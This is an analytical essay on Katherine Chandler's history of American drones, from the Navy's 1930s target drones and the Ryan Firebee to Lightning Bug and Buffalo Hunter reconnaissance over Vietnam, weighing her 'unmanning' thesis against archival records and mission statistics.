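# Katherine Chandler on Cold War Target Drones, Vietnam Reconnaissance Drones and the Predator

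## What Chandler means by "unmanning"

In everyday speech, a drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. American forces used such aircraft as gunnery targets, flying bombs and spy planes long before anyone armed a Predator, and a US government list from 1988 includes more than a hundred models, going back to 1917. Accounts of drone warfare often start after 2001, when the United States began firing missiles at suspected terrorists from remotely flown Predators and many people first heard the word "drone".

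Katherine Chandler has written two long studies of that earlier period. She is an associate professor at Georgetown, and the university's profile, *Kate Chandler*, describes her subject as the intersection of technology, media and politics. Her doctoral dissertation in rhetoric at Berkeley, *Drone Flight and Failure* (Chandler, 2014), covers 1936 to 1973. Her 2020 book, *Unmanning*, covers much of the same history and continues to 1992, with new material on Israel and on a bribery scandal over drone purchases.

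Chandler relied on the papers of Ryan Aeronautical, the San Diego firm that built the Firebee target drone, for the Cold War chapters of her dissertation, along with files at the National Air and Space Museum and declassified Air Force reports on Vietnam. The book also draws on military archives in Tel Aviv. William Wagner, Ryan's public relations manager, set up the company library that became the Ryan collection, and he gathered much of its drone material for his own books on the subject. The collection is therefore strong evidence of how the company wanted people to see its drones, but weaker evidence of why the Air Force bought or stopped buying them.

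In 1936 the chief of the US Navy, William Standley, came back from London impressed by a British radio-controlled target plane, the Queen Bee, and put an officer named Delmar Fahrney in charge of building an American one. Fahrney and a colleague considered several insect names and chose "drone". From 1940 many of the same engineers worked on an attack drone with a television camera in its nose. An operator in another aircraft could steer it into a ship. In September and October 1944, after the Navy had already cancelled the programme, a Navy unit launched 46 of these drones against Japanese positions.

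### Three claims in one word

Unmanning is Chandler's word for presenting a system run by people, machines and media as if no human were acting through it. In her dissertation, she describes it as a negation that links humans and machines while separating them. In the book, the word is slightly broader and covers both the practice of flying aircraft this way and the habit of describing them as if they flew themselves. She also uses "disavowal" to mean denying the human and political part in whatever people credit to the machine.

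There are three separate claims in here. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Part of Chandler's point about "unmanning" is that the aircraft still needs people to work. Fahrney's reports from 1937 support this. On the first test flight under radio control, a "safety pilot", Fred Wallace, sat in the drone while Fahrney steered it from a second plane. The drone lurched about because someone had crossed the controls, so that a signal to turn right banked it left. Nobody spotted the mistake at once because Wallace kept switching off the radio gear and levelling out. That November the team flew the drone empty for the first time. They called this a "nolo" flight, a pun on "solo" that later came to stand for "no live operator", although Wallace was operating the drone by radio from the other plane. A controller on the ground took over for the landing. When he cut the throttle,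 the nose dropped, and the front wheel broke off before he could correct. Chandler comments that a man on board would have caught the drop.

Automation alone wouldn't count against this claim, because somebody still has to design the machine and write its instructions. But if design and maintenance are enough, then no machine has ever been unmanned, and the claim is hard to refute but not very interesting. It becomes interesting when it is about how many people particular flights needed and whether those people's choices changed the outcome. Records of drones completing their missions with hardly any crew, and without anyone's judgement making a difference, would refute that version.

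Chandler also holds that political and institutional conflict decided which projects survived. Her best early case is the television drone. Oscar Smith, the officer who pushed hardest for it, wanted it in combat as soon as possible. John Towers, one of the Navy's first pilots and by then head of its Bureau of Aeronautics, asked for only 500 when between 1,000 and 5,000 were proposed, and later resisted including them in his battle plans for the Pacific. In a history he finished in 1957, Fahrney attributed this partly to Towers's reluctance to see a robot replace an aviator. The timing also supports her view. Admiral Ernest King ended the programme before the combat trial began, so poor results in combat can't have been the reason. In the trial, 29 of the 46 drones detonated, and the officers in charge considered hitting close to half their targets a good record.

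Chandler's own account also gives some support to a more mundane explanation. The first production model was slow, simple and made of plywood, the costs ran far over budget, and the Navy had only twelve of them by early 1943. Fahrney was not a neutral witness. He spent years asking the Navy to recognise him and his colleagues as pioneers of the guided missile, and the Navy's technical historian thought his manuscript needed a complete rewrite. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research for the government, called the project a "fiasco" in 1947 and blamed enthusiasts who didn't understand what they were asking for. Refuting Chandler on this point would require records showing that officials compared rival systems on cost and performance and kept only those that did best. The television drone gives some support to both explanations.

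A more recent history of American unmanned weapons, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), supports Chandler in general terms. According to the Hoover Institution, which hosted the launch, they argue that institutional beliefs, the identities of the armed services and individual leaders helped decide which technologies caught on. Wes Hutto, reviewing the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, liked it but found its account of causes "somewhat ambiguous", since a technology's champions seemed to get their way only when a war came along that suited it. The same doubt applies to Chandler, because it is easier to show that people fought over a project than to show that the fight decided its fate.

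Chandler also argues that calling the aircraft "unmanned" keeps the people and the politics out of sight. In *A Drone Manifesto*, an article for the journal *Catalyst*, she gives the example of a 2015 newspaper headline, "Hacker Killed by Drone Was Islamic State's 'Secret Weapon'". In the headline, the dead man, Junaid Hussain, is a weapon and his killer is a drone. It leaves out the operators, image analysts, lawyers and commanders, as well as the governments they worked for. A reviewer quoted on Rutgers University Press's page for the book goes further, calling the term "unmanned" itself a disavowal that cuts the machine's action off from political accountability.

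This is the hardest of the three to test, because it is about how a word affects its readers. A few signs that people were not fooled count against it. For much of the 1970s and 1980s, the usual military term was "remotely piloted vehicle", which implies a pilot. And after a Predator strike in Afghanistan in 2002, reporters soon asked why the CIA had decided to fire. Chandler can reply that officials answered by pointing to what the drone's camera had shown. Still, her sources are mostly about the word itself, not whether it misled the public.

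### Why she studies crashes

Chandler calls her method genealogy, a term she takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who took it from Nietzsche. A genealogist studies what people thought a thing was at different times, where their plans clashed and what they gave up on, rather than tracing its growth from a single origin. The method suits "drone" because people have used the word for different things. The American military long used it for a plane that gunners shot at, while everyone else uses it for the Predator too. Some Predator pilots wore a patch saying that they were not drones, because they shot back.

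Crashes matter to Chandler because they make visible the crew that people can overlook while a drone is working. A film from July 1944, which Smith's unit made to win support for the television drone, shows this very well. The aircraft stands alone on a runway with palm trees behind it, a title card announces that it is in "nolo" condition, and it takes off with no person in the picture. When the next drone tips onto its nose, men come into the frame to deal with it. Hall (2021), in a *Book review* for *Security Dialogue*, makes the same point about the whole book, that failures reveal the politics. Hall would like to extend the idea beyond aircraft, for instance to police body cameras.

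Chandler counts media as the third part of the drone, after people and machines. Media here means the radio links, television pictures, photographs and films that connect the other two. They changed what it was like to fly a drone. In that 1944 film, the control planes stay seven miles from the target while the operator watches the ship grow on his screen until the picture goes black. Billy Joe Thomas, one of the control pilots, recalled decades later that he "got shot down once or twice", though the gunners had hit the drone and he was miles away. Chandler argues that the screen both put him in the aircraft and kept him safely away from it, and his words strongly support her reading.

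A historian who picks projects that people at the time wrote off can explain how they came to be written off, but can't use them to show that failure was typical. Shiloh Krupar, introducing the *Book Review Symposium* of Williams, Jones and Boyce (2022), writes that in Chandler's book drones "constantly fail and crash". Some did, but the dissertation also describes drones that were successes by any ordinary standard. A company founded by the Hollywood actor Reginald Denny, which began by selling model aeroplane kits, had made more than 10,000 target drones by 1945, and the American military still uses the Firebee as a target.

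### Haraway's cyborg

In *A Drone Manifesto*, Chandler compares the drone with the cyborg, a fusion of organism and machine, in Donna Haraway's 1985 essay "A Cyborg Manifesto". Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, knew that the idea of the cyborg came out of Cold War military research and wanted to put it to other uses. She thought that if the line between human and machine was breaking down, other lines might break down too, such as those between men and women or between public and private life, and that a better politics might result.

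By that definition a drone is already a cyborg, since it flies only when people and machines act together. Chandler objects that no politics of mixture has followed. She writes that drones "dissociate the connected parts they link", and the people responsible for this fusion talk as though it didn't exist. Haraway could celebrate the joining of human and machine, but Chandler first has to get people to admit to it. She proposes the slogan "I am not not a drone" as a way of taking responsibility.

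Chandler criticizes the opponents of drone warfare as well as its publicists. In 2014, after a US drone strike on a wedding procession in Yemen had killed twelve civilians, the antiwar group CODEPINK staged a mock strike on a wedding outside the White House, with a blonde American as the bride. Chandler supports holding the US government accountable for such deaths, but she thinks the performance replaced the Yemenis with people an American audience would pity more easily. It also kept a neat border between "here" and "there" that the real strike had crossed, since by some reports the Yemeni government had supplied the intelligence.

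This approach may make it harder to say who should answer for a strike, because it treats the strike as the work of a network that includes analysts, satellites, lawyers and a foreign government. Chandler recognizes this problem and says plainly that these complications don't absolve the United States, but she doesn't really explain how to divide the blame.

### The family tree

Chandler is arguing with histories written mostly by people interested in how the aircraft worked and how armed forces used them. Her main example is Laurence Newcome's *Unmanned Aviation* (2004), which draws the history as a tree, with radio-controlled aircraft at the base and branches leading to target drones, cruise missiles and today's unmanned aircraft. Michael Armitage, Steve Zaloga and Thomas Ehrhard differ from Newcome on the details, but in her view they too tell a story of better communications and computers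 leading up to the present.

A tree is a better model of drone history than Chandler's criticism might suggest. It has room for dead branches, and it reflects the fact that engineers built new drones out of old ones. The first television-guided drone was a converted plane that had earlier been used to control target drones, and the reconnaissance drones of the 1960s grew out of the Firebee. Chandler traces these lines herself, and she grants that the writers she criticizes admit how hard the history is to put in order.

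Newcome and Chandler disagree about why particular drone projects ended, and the records can settle at least some of these cases. In Newcome's account, a line of development usually ended because it reached a technical limit or lost out to something better, and the television drone was simply too early. Chandler thinks administrators ended many projects for reasons that had little to do with how well the aircraft flew, and that calling the result "evolution" hides their role.

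Beryl Pong, who reviewed the book for Society and Space, admired Chandler's method, especially her close reading of the language in press releases, memoirs and technical reports. Pong found that Chandler's five case studies can give a "more constricted view of drone history" than Antoine Bousquet's and Caren Kaplan's histories of seeing and killing from the air, which cover far more time and territory, but she thought the depth of the case studies made up for this.

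The dissertation's narrow scope somewhat weakens its argument with Newcome. Its cases are American apart from the Israeli chapter, and it follows only two families of aircraft in detail, the Navy's drones and the Firebee. If engineers in other countries, working under quite different institutions, ended up with much the same machines, that would strongly support the tree, and Chandler's cases can't rule out that possibility.

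## The Firebee target drone and the case for a spy plane without a pilot

By the late 1940s American gunners needed practice against jets, but the propeller-driven targets left over from the war were too slow. In 1948 Ryan Aeronautical won a military competition to build a faster target. The top priority in the specification was a speed of Mach 0.832, followed by an endurance of more than 30 minutes and a ceiling of 40,000 feet. Ryan's design, the Q-2 Firebee, first flew in 1951. It had a stubby body and short wings, and it came apart into five main sections, each held on by four bolts except the tail cone.

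The Navy's first drones had carried safety pilots during testing, but the Firebee had no cockpit. It couldn't take off or land like an ordinary aeroplane. A crew launched it from the ground or dropped it from under the wing of a converted bomber, and it came down by parachute when its fuel ran out.

### How an operator flew it

Two Ryan engineers, C. T. Turner and G. R. Cota, described the control system in a paper that the Air Force cleared for release in 1981. Chandler relies on this paper in her dissertation. The first Firebee responded to five radio commands: climb, dive, turn left or right, fly straight and level, and raise or lower the engine speed. Its control system was simpler than the Navy's system of the 1930s, which used a telephone dial.

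In early tests, operators kept stalling the Firebee. An aircraft stalls when it climbs too steeply for its speed and its wings stop producing enough lift to hold it up. A pilot on board can see the horizon tilt and feel the aircraft slowing, and the operator of an older target drone could at least watch it from the ground. The Firebee flew too far and too fast for its operators to do that.

The engineers' solution was to automate part of the operator's job. They worked out which engine power and speed went with a given rate of climb or dive, and built those settings into the drone. In outline, the operator started a climb by moving a stick on a small control box, which sent the "climb" signal by radio. The drone's onboard controls then set the nose and engine to the preset positions for climbing. The operator followed the drone's rise through radar and altimeter readings, which equipment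 on the ground plotted as a line on a chart, and then decided whether to send another command.

The operator chose the manoeuvre, but the engineers had preset how the aircraft would carry it out, which made the Firebee depend less on the operator's skill and more on the engineers' calculations. The stalls are good evidence for Chandler's claim that these aircraft depended on people, since a poor decision on the ground could bring one down.

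### "The Bee with an Electronic Brain"

In 1953 the Department of Defense lifted some of the secrecy around the Firebee, and Ryan's publicists began promoting it. In March the company magazine ran an article called "The Bee with an Electronic Brain", which described the drone flashing across the sky in response to "ghost like controls that may be miles away". A caption for a press photograph taken over the white dunes of New Mexico called the drone "obedient" and the sight "as eerie as an uninhabited missile from another planet". Another caption compared the drone to a parasite leaving its "mother" plane and described it streaking off "under its own power".

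The "brain" was presumably just the presets, a table of engine settings. Chandler traces the language to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which was fashionable at the time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948 after the Greek word for steersman, five years after he wrote its founding paper with Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow. They proposed describing anything, living or not, by its inputs (outside events that change its behaviour) and its outputs (the changes it makes in its surroundings). They thought that a homing torpedo, for example, has a purpose built in because it steers itself towards a target, whereas a gun has a purpose only if the person firing it has one.

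An engineer can treat a device as a "black box", knowing what goes in and what comes out without looking at the workings. Historians of technology often use the phrase to criticize devices whose users have stopped asking who designed them and why. In *A Drone Manifesto*, Chandler wants to add to that criticism. The Firebee's black box was the operator's control unit, where person and machine met. Ryan's article called this box the "push button heart" of the project and had it "govern" the engine. In her view, such descriptions combine the operator's decision and the drone's movement into a single unit, then credit the movement to the drone, reducing the operator to one more input.

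The comparison with the torpedo supports Chandler here. A homing torpedo detects that it is off course and corrects itself, but with the Firebee, someone on the ground had to notice that the drone was in the wrong place and send a command to fix it. The feedback that was supposed to make a machine purposeful went through a person, although the phrase "electronic brain" implied that it happened inside the aircraft.

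It is less clear that Ryan's writers had cybernetics in mind. Chandler says in a note that she can't tell how far the theory influenced the engineers, and argues only that the publicity drew on ideas that were widespread by then. But the term "black box" was older than the theory. She quotes a dictionary example from a 1932 aviation magazine, which mentions a "little black box" on a destroyer for sending control messages. The example describes much the same kind of object, eleven years before the paper by Wiener and his colleagues.

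The publicity also didn't hide the operators very well. The magazine article mentions a ground control station and says that "other men on the ground" track the drone. The caption about the parasite says that the Firebee's speed and manoeuvres "are controlled from the ground". Chandler knows this, and treats the mixture of lonely alien and obedient servant as the contradiction that unmanning depends on. A simpler reading is that a publicist wanted a target drone to sound exciting. The publicity didn't work especially well, since Chandler's *A Bee with an Electronic Brain* says that the Firebee and its relatives attracted little public interest compared with other aerospace projects of the time.

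### From target to spy plane

The suggestion that a Firebee could take photographs came from Ray Ballweg, a vice-president of Hycon, which made the camera for the U-2 spy plane. The CIA had been sending the U-2, which flew above 70,000 feet, over the Soviet Union since July 1956. In 1959 Lieutenant Colonel Lloyd Ryan and Colonel Harold Wood, who worked on reconnaissance at Air Force headquarters, were in the basement of the Pentagon discussing what would happen when the Soviets shot one down. Ballweg visited them within the next few days and suggested using drones. Lloyd Ryan recalled that they answered "what drone?", because neither officer knew anything about them.

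Richard Leghorn, a reconnaissance officer who had gone to work for Kodak, had already proposed spying with unmanned aircraft in 1951, but the Air Force had done little about it. This time Ballweg contacted Ryan Aeronautical. The company gave the job to Robert Schwanhausser, who had worked on the Firebee for the Air Force, and he and nine engineers spent three months on a plan. Lloyd Ryan coached them on what the Air Force would want. Hycon eventually got the camera contract.

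On 21 April 1960 Schwanhausser told an Air Force panel that a modified Firebee could fly 1,100 nautical miles at 50,000 feet. He said that sending piloted U-2s over unfriendly countries created unnecessary risks, and that the answer was "the logical evolution of the unmanned Firebee drone system". Chandler thinks the company wouldn't have known how vulnerable the U-2 was, because the programme was highly secret. But in this quotation, which comes from Wagner's company history, Schwanhausser names the aircraft and refers to its secret flights before the shootdown that exposed them, so somebody had evidently told him a lot about the programme.

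The offer was modest. The drone would fly some 20,000 feet lower than the U-2, and the Air Force and the CIA had just concluded that the newest Soviet missiles could reach even the U-2. Its small size would make it harder to detect, but its main attraction was that it had no pilot.

On 1 May a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted out and the Soviets captured him. The White House said that a weather plane had strayed off course. Then the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the pilot was alive, and later that month he walked out of a summit in Paris before the talks began. Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union. Schwanhausser remembered that, for the drone's supporters, "things started to happen very rapidly".

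That summer Ryan got its first exploratory contract, for a project called Red Wagon. Its engineers tried non-conductive paint and radar-absorbing blankets to make the drone harder to detect, and in August the company president wrote to the Air Force about how he would run the full programme. The project then stopped. According to Chandler, who draws on Wagner, the Secretary of Defense sent the next contract back with a note that read, "I thought we weren't going in this direction."

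Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, gives a fuller explanation, based partly on declassified documents. The proposed contract was worth $70 million and had the support of the Air Force chief of staff, the deputy secretary of defense and the CIA. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, blocked it because he wanted to keep airborne reconnaissance funding focused on Oxcart, a very fast piloted spy plane that the CIA was already building. Ehrhard dates Brown's veto to 1961, so the note in Wagner's story may record a separate refusal.

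Supporters of the drone kept arguing for it inside the government. A 1961 position paper, "Alternative Reconnaissance Systems", listed the advantages of pilotless aircraft. The first was that the president's approval would be easier to get because of "the absence of a possible prisoner". On 2 February 1962 the Air Force gave Ryan $1.1 million to convert four Firebees into photographic aircraft. The money came from the National Reconnaissance Office, a new and secret agency for spy satellites and aircraft. Ehrhard describes the small conversion job as a way round the drone's powerful competitors.

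### How logical was the evolution?

"Evolution" is a fair description of the engineering. The 1962 aircraft was a modified Firebee, and its descendants came in more than two dozen versions over the next thirteen years. But Schwanhausser was making a sales pitch, and the phrase made the next step sound inevitable when it wasn't. Getting as far as Red Wagon took a camera company looking for business, two worried officers and a captured pilot, and then one official was able to stop it.

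Red Wagon also seems to have had little in common with the Firebee. *Very early Teledyne Ryan UAVs*, an aviation forum thread, includes a post by AeroFranz that describes a design with long straight wings and an engine on its back, competing with a Boeing proposal called Blue Scooter. The post is a hobbyist's summary of a magazine article, so it deserves some caution, but it agrees with Ehrhard, who writes that the 1962 contract paid for minimal changes to a target drone instead of a new aircraft designed for reconnaissance. If so, the Air Force got a modified Firebee partly because it had failed to get something better.

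Brown's veto is ambiguous evidence for Chandler's claim that political and institutional conflict decided which drones survived. It was part of a fight over the same funds, but Brown may simply have thought that Oxcart was the better aircraft. Oxcart was meant to fly far higher and faster than any Firebee. Brown also doesn't seem to have been prejudiced against aircraft without pilots, since a few years later, as Secretary of the Air Force, he enthusiastically supported a different and much faster drone. The revival in 1962 is better evidence for Chandler, because by then the drone's supporters were openly putting politics first.

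Turner and Cota leave nearly all of this out. They explain the change from target to spy plane through changes to the aircraft, such as longer wings for flying higher. They write that "the total Firebee evolution was not planned" and that the targets programme, like Topsy, "just grew." Topsy is an enslaved girl in Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852). When Miss Ophelia, a white woman from New England, asks who made her, Topsy says that nobody did, as far as she knows, and that she expects she just "grow'd".

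In her dissertation, Chandler discusses the word "nobody". She reads the comparison as presenting the Firebee as something that made itself, which hides the people who paid for it, argued over it and redesigned it. In her book, she also finds a racial meaning in the phrase. Beryl Pong's review for Society and Space quotes the book's claim that the comparison ties the drone's apparent ability to develop on its own to "a racially circumscribed ideal of social evolution".

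The first reading is convincing, and the novel strengthens it by showing that Topsy did not just grow. In the same chapter she says that a speculator raised her with many other children, and another character explains that such men bought children young to sell later. Ryan's engineers took a line about a child whose owners had kept her from knowing where she came from and applied it to a product whose customers were well documented. The racial reading needs more evidence than this one idiom, because "grew like Topsy" was a stock phrase that many people used without thinking of slavery. Chandler criticizes Turner and Cota even though she agrees with them that nobody planned the Firebee's development. She objects that they left out the people whose unplanned decisions produced it.

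### *Nobody's Perfect*

Ryan also made a comedy about its own failures, a fifteen-minute company film called *Nobody's Perfect* that sets crashes of the firm's aircraft, with and without pilots, to ragtime and military marches. Three men in black inspect the remains of a Firebee while the narrator explains that the company keeps professional mourners on the payroll. In another scene, at a control station in Florida, a man with a gun and a cigar holds up a sign saying "Take this drone to Havana". An operator's hand moves the controls, and the needle plotting the drone's course swings south. Chandler points out that the hijacking removes the advantage of an unmanned aircraft, because the enemy can still capture the person flying it.

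Near the end of the film, two pairs of hands fight over the knobs on a control panel while a voice says "up" and "down". The film then cuts to a Firebee that drops from its launch plane, rises and explodes against the wing, and the voice says, "Up, I told you so."

The footage showed a real collision, which Schwanhausser called the drone programme's only near-fatality. Two Ryan engineers, Bob Todd and Bernie Paul, were on the launch plane in January 1966 and wrote a report. The countdown was normal. The drone fell 10 to 15 feet below the right wing, moved forward, then pitched up at about 20 degrees and hit the outer starboard engine. Debris punched a hole in the fuselage, and the launch plane lost six feet of the horizontal stabilizer on its tail. It landed safely half an hour after the distress call. Paul blamed a circuitry failure that had left the drone's elevator set to climb at launch.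 The engineers changed the circuits afterwards.

This case is awkward for the idea that publicity hides the part people play in what a machine does, because a machine failed and the company's own film blamed two imaginary people. Chandler uses the film mostly to show how entangled people and aircraft were, and it does show that. But it also shows that Ryan was willing to include operators when they were funny. Ryan left out the people who were in danger. The film gives no sign that Todd and Paul were aboard the launch plane, and a viewer who knew they were would probably not have found the scene funny.

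According to Wagner and his co-author William Sloan, Schwanhausser showed the film to Israeli Air Force officers who came to San Diego in 1970 to look at reconnaissance drones. They enjoyed it, and one reaction was that a company able to laugh at its mistakes must have fixed them. "It sold us," the visitors reportedly said. Wagner and Sloan are both former Ryan employees, and the dates in their story don't quite fit. The San Diego museum that holds the film dates it to 1972, though there may have been an earlier cut. The film's jokes make sense only to viewers who already know that a drone has a crew.

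### Does "unmanned" hide anyone?

An obvious objection to Chandler is that "unmanned" just means nobody is on board, which was true of the Firebee and doesn't deny that somebody was flying it from the ground. Her dissertation says the word replaced "nolo", which stood for "no live operator". If anything, the older term was more misleading, since there always was a live operator.

Another weakness is that much of her evidence from 1953 is advertising, which shows what Ryan's publicists thought would impress readers. Engineers and officers may have believed something quite different. The engineers knew that operators mattered, because they had added the presets to stop operators from stalling the drone.

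The 1961 position paper gives Chandler a better reply than the publicity does, because in it officials were arguing with each other about what to buy. It recommended that future overflights be unmanned for "political, diplomatic and public acceptability", and listed those reasons ahead of the drone's small size and simpler design. So people inside the government treated the missing pilot as a political advantage. Their argument rested on the fact that the Soviets couldn't put an empty aircraft on trial, and they weren't pretending that the aircraft flew itself.

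Removing the pilot made it easier for a government to deny what it had done. In Paris, Khrushchev complained about the "aggressive intelligence flights", and a drone would have crossed the same border for the same purpose. But Powers, alive and in custody, had ruined the story about the weather plane. A wrecked drone might also have exposed the lie, but it couldn't have answered questions. This is close to what Chandler means by disavowal, although here officials who had ordered a flight would be doing the denying, and the word "unmanned" would hardly matter.

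Later events suggest that the paper was right about the politics. In the mid-1960s, Ehrhard reports, a senior official named Vance said of another secret drone that the country would "never again allow a Francis Gary Powers situation to develop", and that only satellites or drones would fly over hostile territory. When China shot down an American drone in November 1964, the story made the front page of the *New York Times* and American officials said they were "baffled", but there was little controversy. Ehrhard takes this as a sign of how little political harm a lost drone did. The comparison with 1960 is imperfect, though, because Washington had no summit with Beijing for the incident to disrupt.

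## Reconnaissance drones over Vietnam and what their pictures showed

In 1946 the US Army and Navy tested two nuclear bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and flew remotely operated aircraft to photograph the explosions. Chandler's book covers these tests in the same chapter as Vietnam. Beryl Pong's review for Society and Space describes Chandler's reading of a scrapbook from the operation, now at the National Air and Space Museum. Pictures of the islanders' last days on the atoll and a collection of their stories appear in a separate section called "Natives". Chandler argues that the United States erased the islanders by documenting them this way, because the rest of the scrapbook could then be a story about American technology in which nobody loses a home. She makes a similar argument about the photographs that drones took over Vietnam.

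### Big Safari

The 1962 contract to put cameras in four Firebees came through Big Safari, an Air Force programme set up about ten years earlier to convert aircraft quickly for special reconnaissance jobs. Lloyd Ryan said it avoided the usual development command "with all the approval chains". Ryan Aeronautical had ninety days to do the work. Its engineers added a 35-inch section to the fuselage for extra fuel and fitted Hycon's camera in the nose. They combined a gyrocompass with a timer made from a telephone stepping switch to turn the drone onto a new heading after a set interval.

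Chandler's dissertation retells stories about the test flights that Schwanhausser gave in a 1971 interview. On the first long flight, in April 1962, he used the real camera instead of a dummy. The officer in charge of drones at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico went to the base commander, and the team heard that this flight would be its last. The drone came back to within 1,800 yards of its planned landing spot, and commanders in Washington settled the dispute. On the second flight, the drone photographed test targets on the ground. The team took the film to a secret laboratory in Los Angeles, found the targets on it, and flew it to Washington to show people.

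On 3 May the drone briefly lost contact with the system tracking its altitude, and its parachute opened automatically. It landed 8,000 feet up in the Magdalena Mountains, 120 miles from Holloman. A military helicopter sent to retrieve it crashed. The Air Force wanted to burn the drone to keep it secret, but only two were in working order, so Ryan sent employees with holstered guns to take it apart and carry it out. The drone was flying again within days and photographed the wrecked helicopter.

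Chandler thinks these stories turned failure into part of the project's appeal. That seems right, although Schwanhausser was helping to sell reconnaissance drones to Israel at about the same time and had good reason to tell the stories that way. Chandler also sees a reference to hunting in the name "Big Safari", and again in "Buffalo Hunter", the later code name for low-altitude flights over Southeast Asia. This is weak evidence, because she found no explanation of the name "Big Safari" and the Air Force had earlier called its drone operations Blue Spring, Bumble Bug and Bumpy Action.

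The converted drones nearly went to Cuba around the time of the 1962 missile crisis. According to Ehrhard, the launch plane was already taxiing when General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, stopped the mission. Lloyd Ryan, one of the drone's main supporters, had asked LeMay to cancel it because he wanted to keep the aircraft secret for use over the Soviet Union. As far as Chandler can tell, the drone never flew there.

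### A mission from Okinawa

In August 1964, after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the Air Force sent its reconnaissance drones, by then called Lightning Bugs, to Kadena Air Base on Okinawa. The first missions went over southern China, and Ehrhard writes that each drone left the base with Nationalist Chinese markings. The markings were meant to let Washington deny that the aircraft was American, which makes them a much plainer case of disavowal than the word "unmanned".

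In a letter that October, Schwanhausser described the preparations. The crew arrived at about 3:30 in the morning and programmed two drones by hand. One man read out the flight plan while another patched it into the drone's controls, then they swapped places to check it. Air Force men worked on one drone and Ryan employees on the other, then each team checked the other's work. The two teams had also done the navigation calculations separately.

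Between seven and eight o'clock, a DC-130, a converted cargo plane, launched the drones from under its wings. Each drone followed a programmed course and checked its position every seven miles with Doppler radar, which measures movement over the ground from changes in the frequency of the echoes. If the radar failed, the drone used dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading, speed and time. A crew in a radar van on Taiwan tracked its return. The drone came down by parachute, a helicopter collected it, and a courier jet took the film to Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska. Ryan's employees had no official access to the pictures.

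On the first mission Chandler describes, the drone landed in a rice paddy and its parachute failed to release, so the wind dragged it until it flipped over. The helicopter crew hurried because, in a Ryan employee's words, they were attracting "a lot of strangers". Chandler points out that the strangers were the people who lived there. The first seven missions produced only two reels of film. Carl Schuster, a retired naval intelligence officer writing for HistoryNet, says this nearly led the Air Force to cancel the programme.

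The dissertation is wrong about where the drones went next, since it places Da Nang in Thailand. Paul Elder, an Air Force historian, gives the correct bases in Pacific Air Forces' *Buffalo Hunter, 1970-1972* (1973). The launch planes flew from Bien Hoa in South Vietnam until July 1970 and then from U-Tapao in Thailand. The recovery helicopters flew from Da Nang, also in South Vietnam, until November 1972 and then from Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. By then the helicopters were catching most drones in mid-air by their parachutes, and the film went to Tan Son Nhut, near Saigon, instead of Omaha.

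### Two degrees off course

On 21 September 1964 a drone flew about two degrees left of its planned course. Over 100 nautical miles, that error puts an aircraft about 3.5 miles off course. Such errors didn't matter much at first, because the early Lightning Bugs flew so high that their cameras covered a wide area.

Accurate navigation mattered a lot once the Air Force began flying the drones low. From 1966 it flew some drones below the monsoon clouds, and the main Buffalo Hunter model flew at 500 to 1,500 feet. At 500 feet, a drone had to pass within about half a mile to a mile of a target to get a usable picture. But after 100 nautical miles, its navigation system had only an even chance of putting it within three miles of where it should be. If the errors followed a bell curve, an uncorrected drone would have passed within a mile of its target about 30 per cent of the time. An officer on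 the launch plane could correct the drone's course by radio, but he usually did so only when it was at least two miles off, and he knew his own plane's position only to within 500 yards at best.

Chandler's dissertation says that in more than 1,000 Buffalo Hunter missions, drones sought over 13,000 targets and photographed close to 5,000. The yearly figures that Elder printed for Pacific Air Forces differ slightly:

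| Year | Drones launched | Drones lost | Targets sought | Targets photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 292 | 39 | 2,178 | 791 (36%) |
| 1971 | 286 | 30 | 4,429 | 1,669 (38%) |
| 1972 | 498 | 52 | 6,335 | 2,543 (40%) |
| Total | 1,076 | 121 | 12,942 | 5,003 (39%) |

Navigation errors caused 47 per cent of the misses and weather 29 per cent. Most of the rest happened because the drone did not return.

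Whitmore (2017), an Air Force officer who had flown Predators, counts 3,435 drone flights up to 1975 in the thesis *Lightning in a Bottle*. Chandler gives more than 3,000 up to 1973. The first model to deploy flew 78 missions, which Chandler says was 2.6 per aircraft. This matches Whitmore's table, in which 61.5 per cent of those flights returned, so 30 drones were lost, or one for every 2.6 flights. By 1972 a Buffalo Hunter drone lasted 9.6 flights on average.

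The causes of the drone losses are less certain. Schuster puts total losses at 544 and attributes about two-thirds of them to the enemy, while Ehrhard says that 200 were lost in combat. Of the 69 losses in 1970 and 1971, Pacific Air Forces could confirm enemy action in only 15, and another 13 were unexplained.

### Was this failure?

The average Buffalo Hunter drone was sent after twelve targets and photographed between four and five of them. Chandler writes of "the sixty percent that did not find their assigned target", but that figure is the share of targets missed, not the share of flights that failed.

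Without the drones, there would often have been no pictures. During Linebacker II, the American bombing campaign of December 1972, cloud covered most of the sky over North Vietnam. Piloted RF-4C reconnaissance jets flew 12 missions and got complete coverage of 49 targets. Low-altitude drones flew 77 missions and covered 632 targets, about twice as many per flight. General John Vogt, who commanded the Seventh Air Force in Saigon, said he knew of "no other way" to get the information. An officer in the unit that interpreted the film called the drones' photography "the best we have--if it is on target".

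The Air Force sometimes planned to lose a drone. On 13 February 1966 it sent one over North Vietnam as bait for a Soviet-made SA-2 missile. Before the missile destroyed it, the drone picked up and relayed the signals that guided the missile and set off its warhead. American engineers used these signals to design equipment that warned pilots of an attack and jammed the missile. The mission was one of the programme's greatest successes, though it would count as a failure if every crash did.

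Ehrhard estimates that the low-altitude drones cost $350 million to buy and operate in 1969 alone, and that almost 30 people were directly involved in each mission. Some of those people flew close to danger, and fighters had to protect the launch planes in the riskier areas. Elder wrote that the operation had never lost a crew member, but we can't tell from this how many pilots the drones saved. Ehrhard doubts that commanders would have sent piloted reconnaissance planes to many of the same places. He also points out that drones flew only 12 per cent of American reconnaissance missions in 1972, and about 3 per cent over the whole war.

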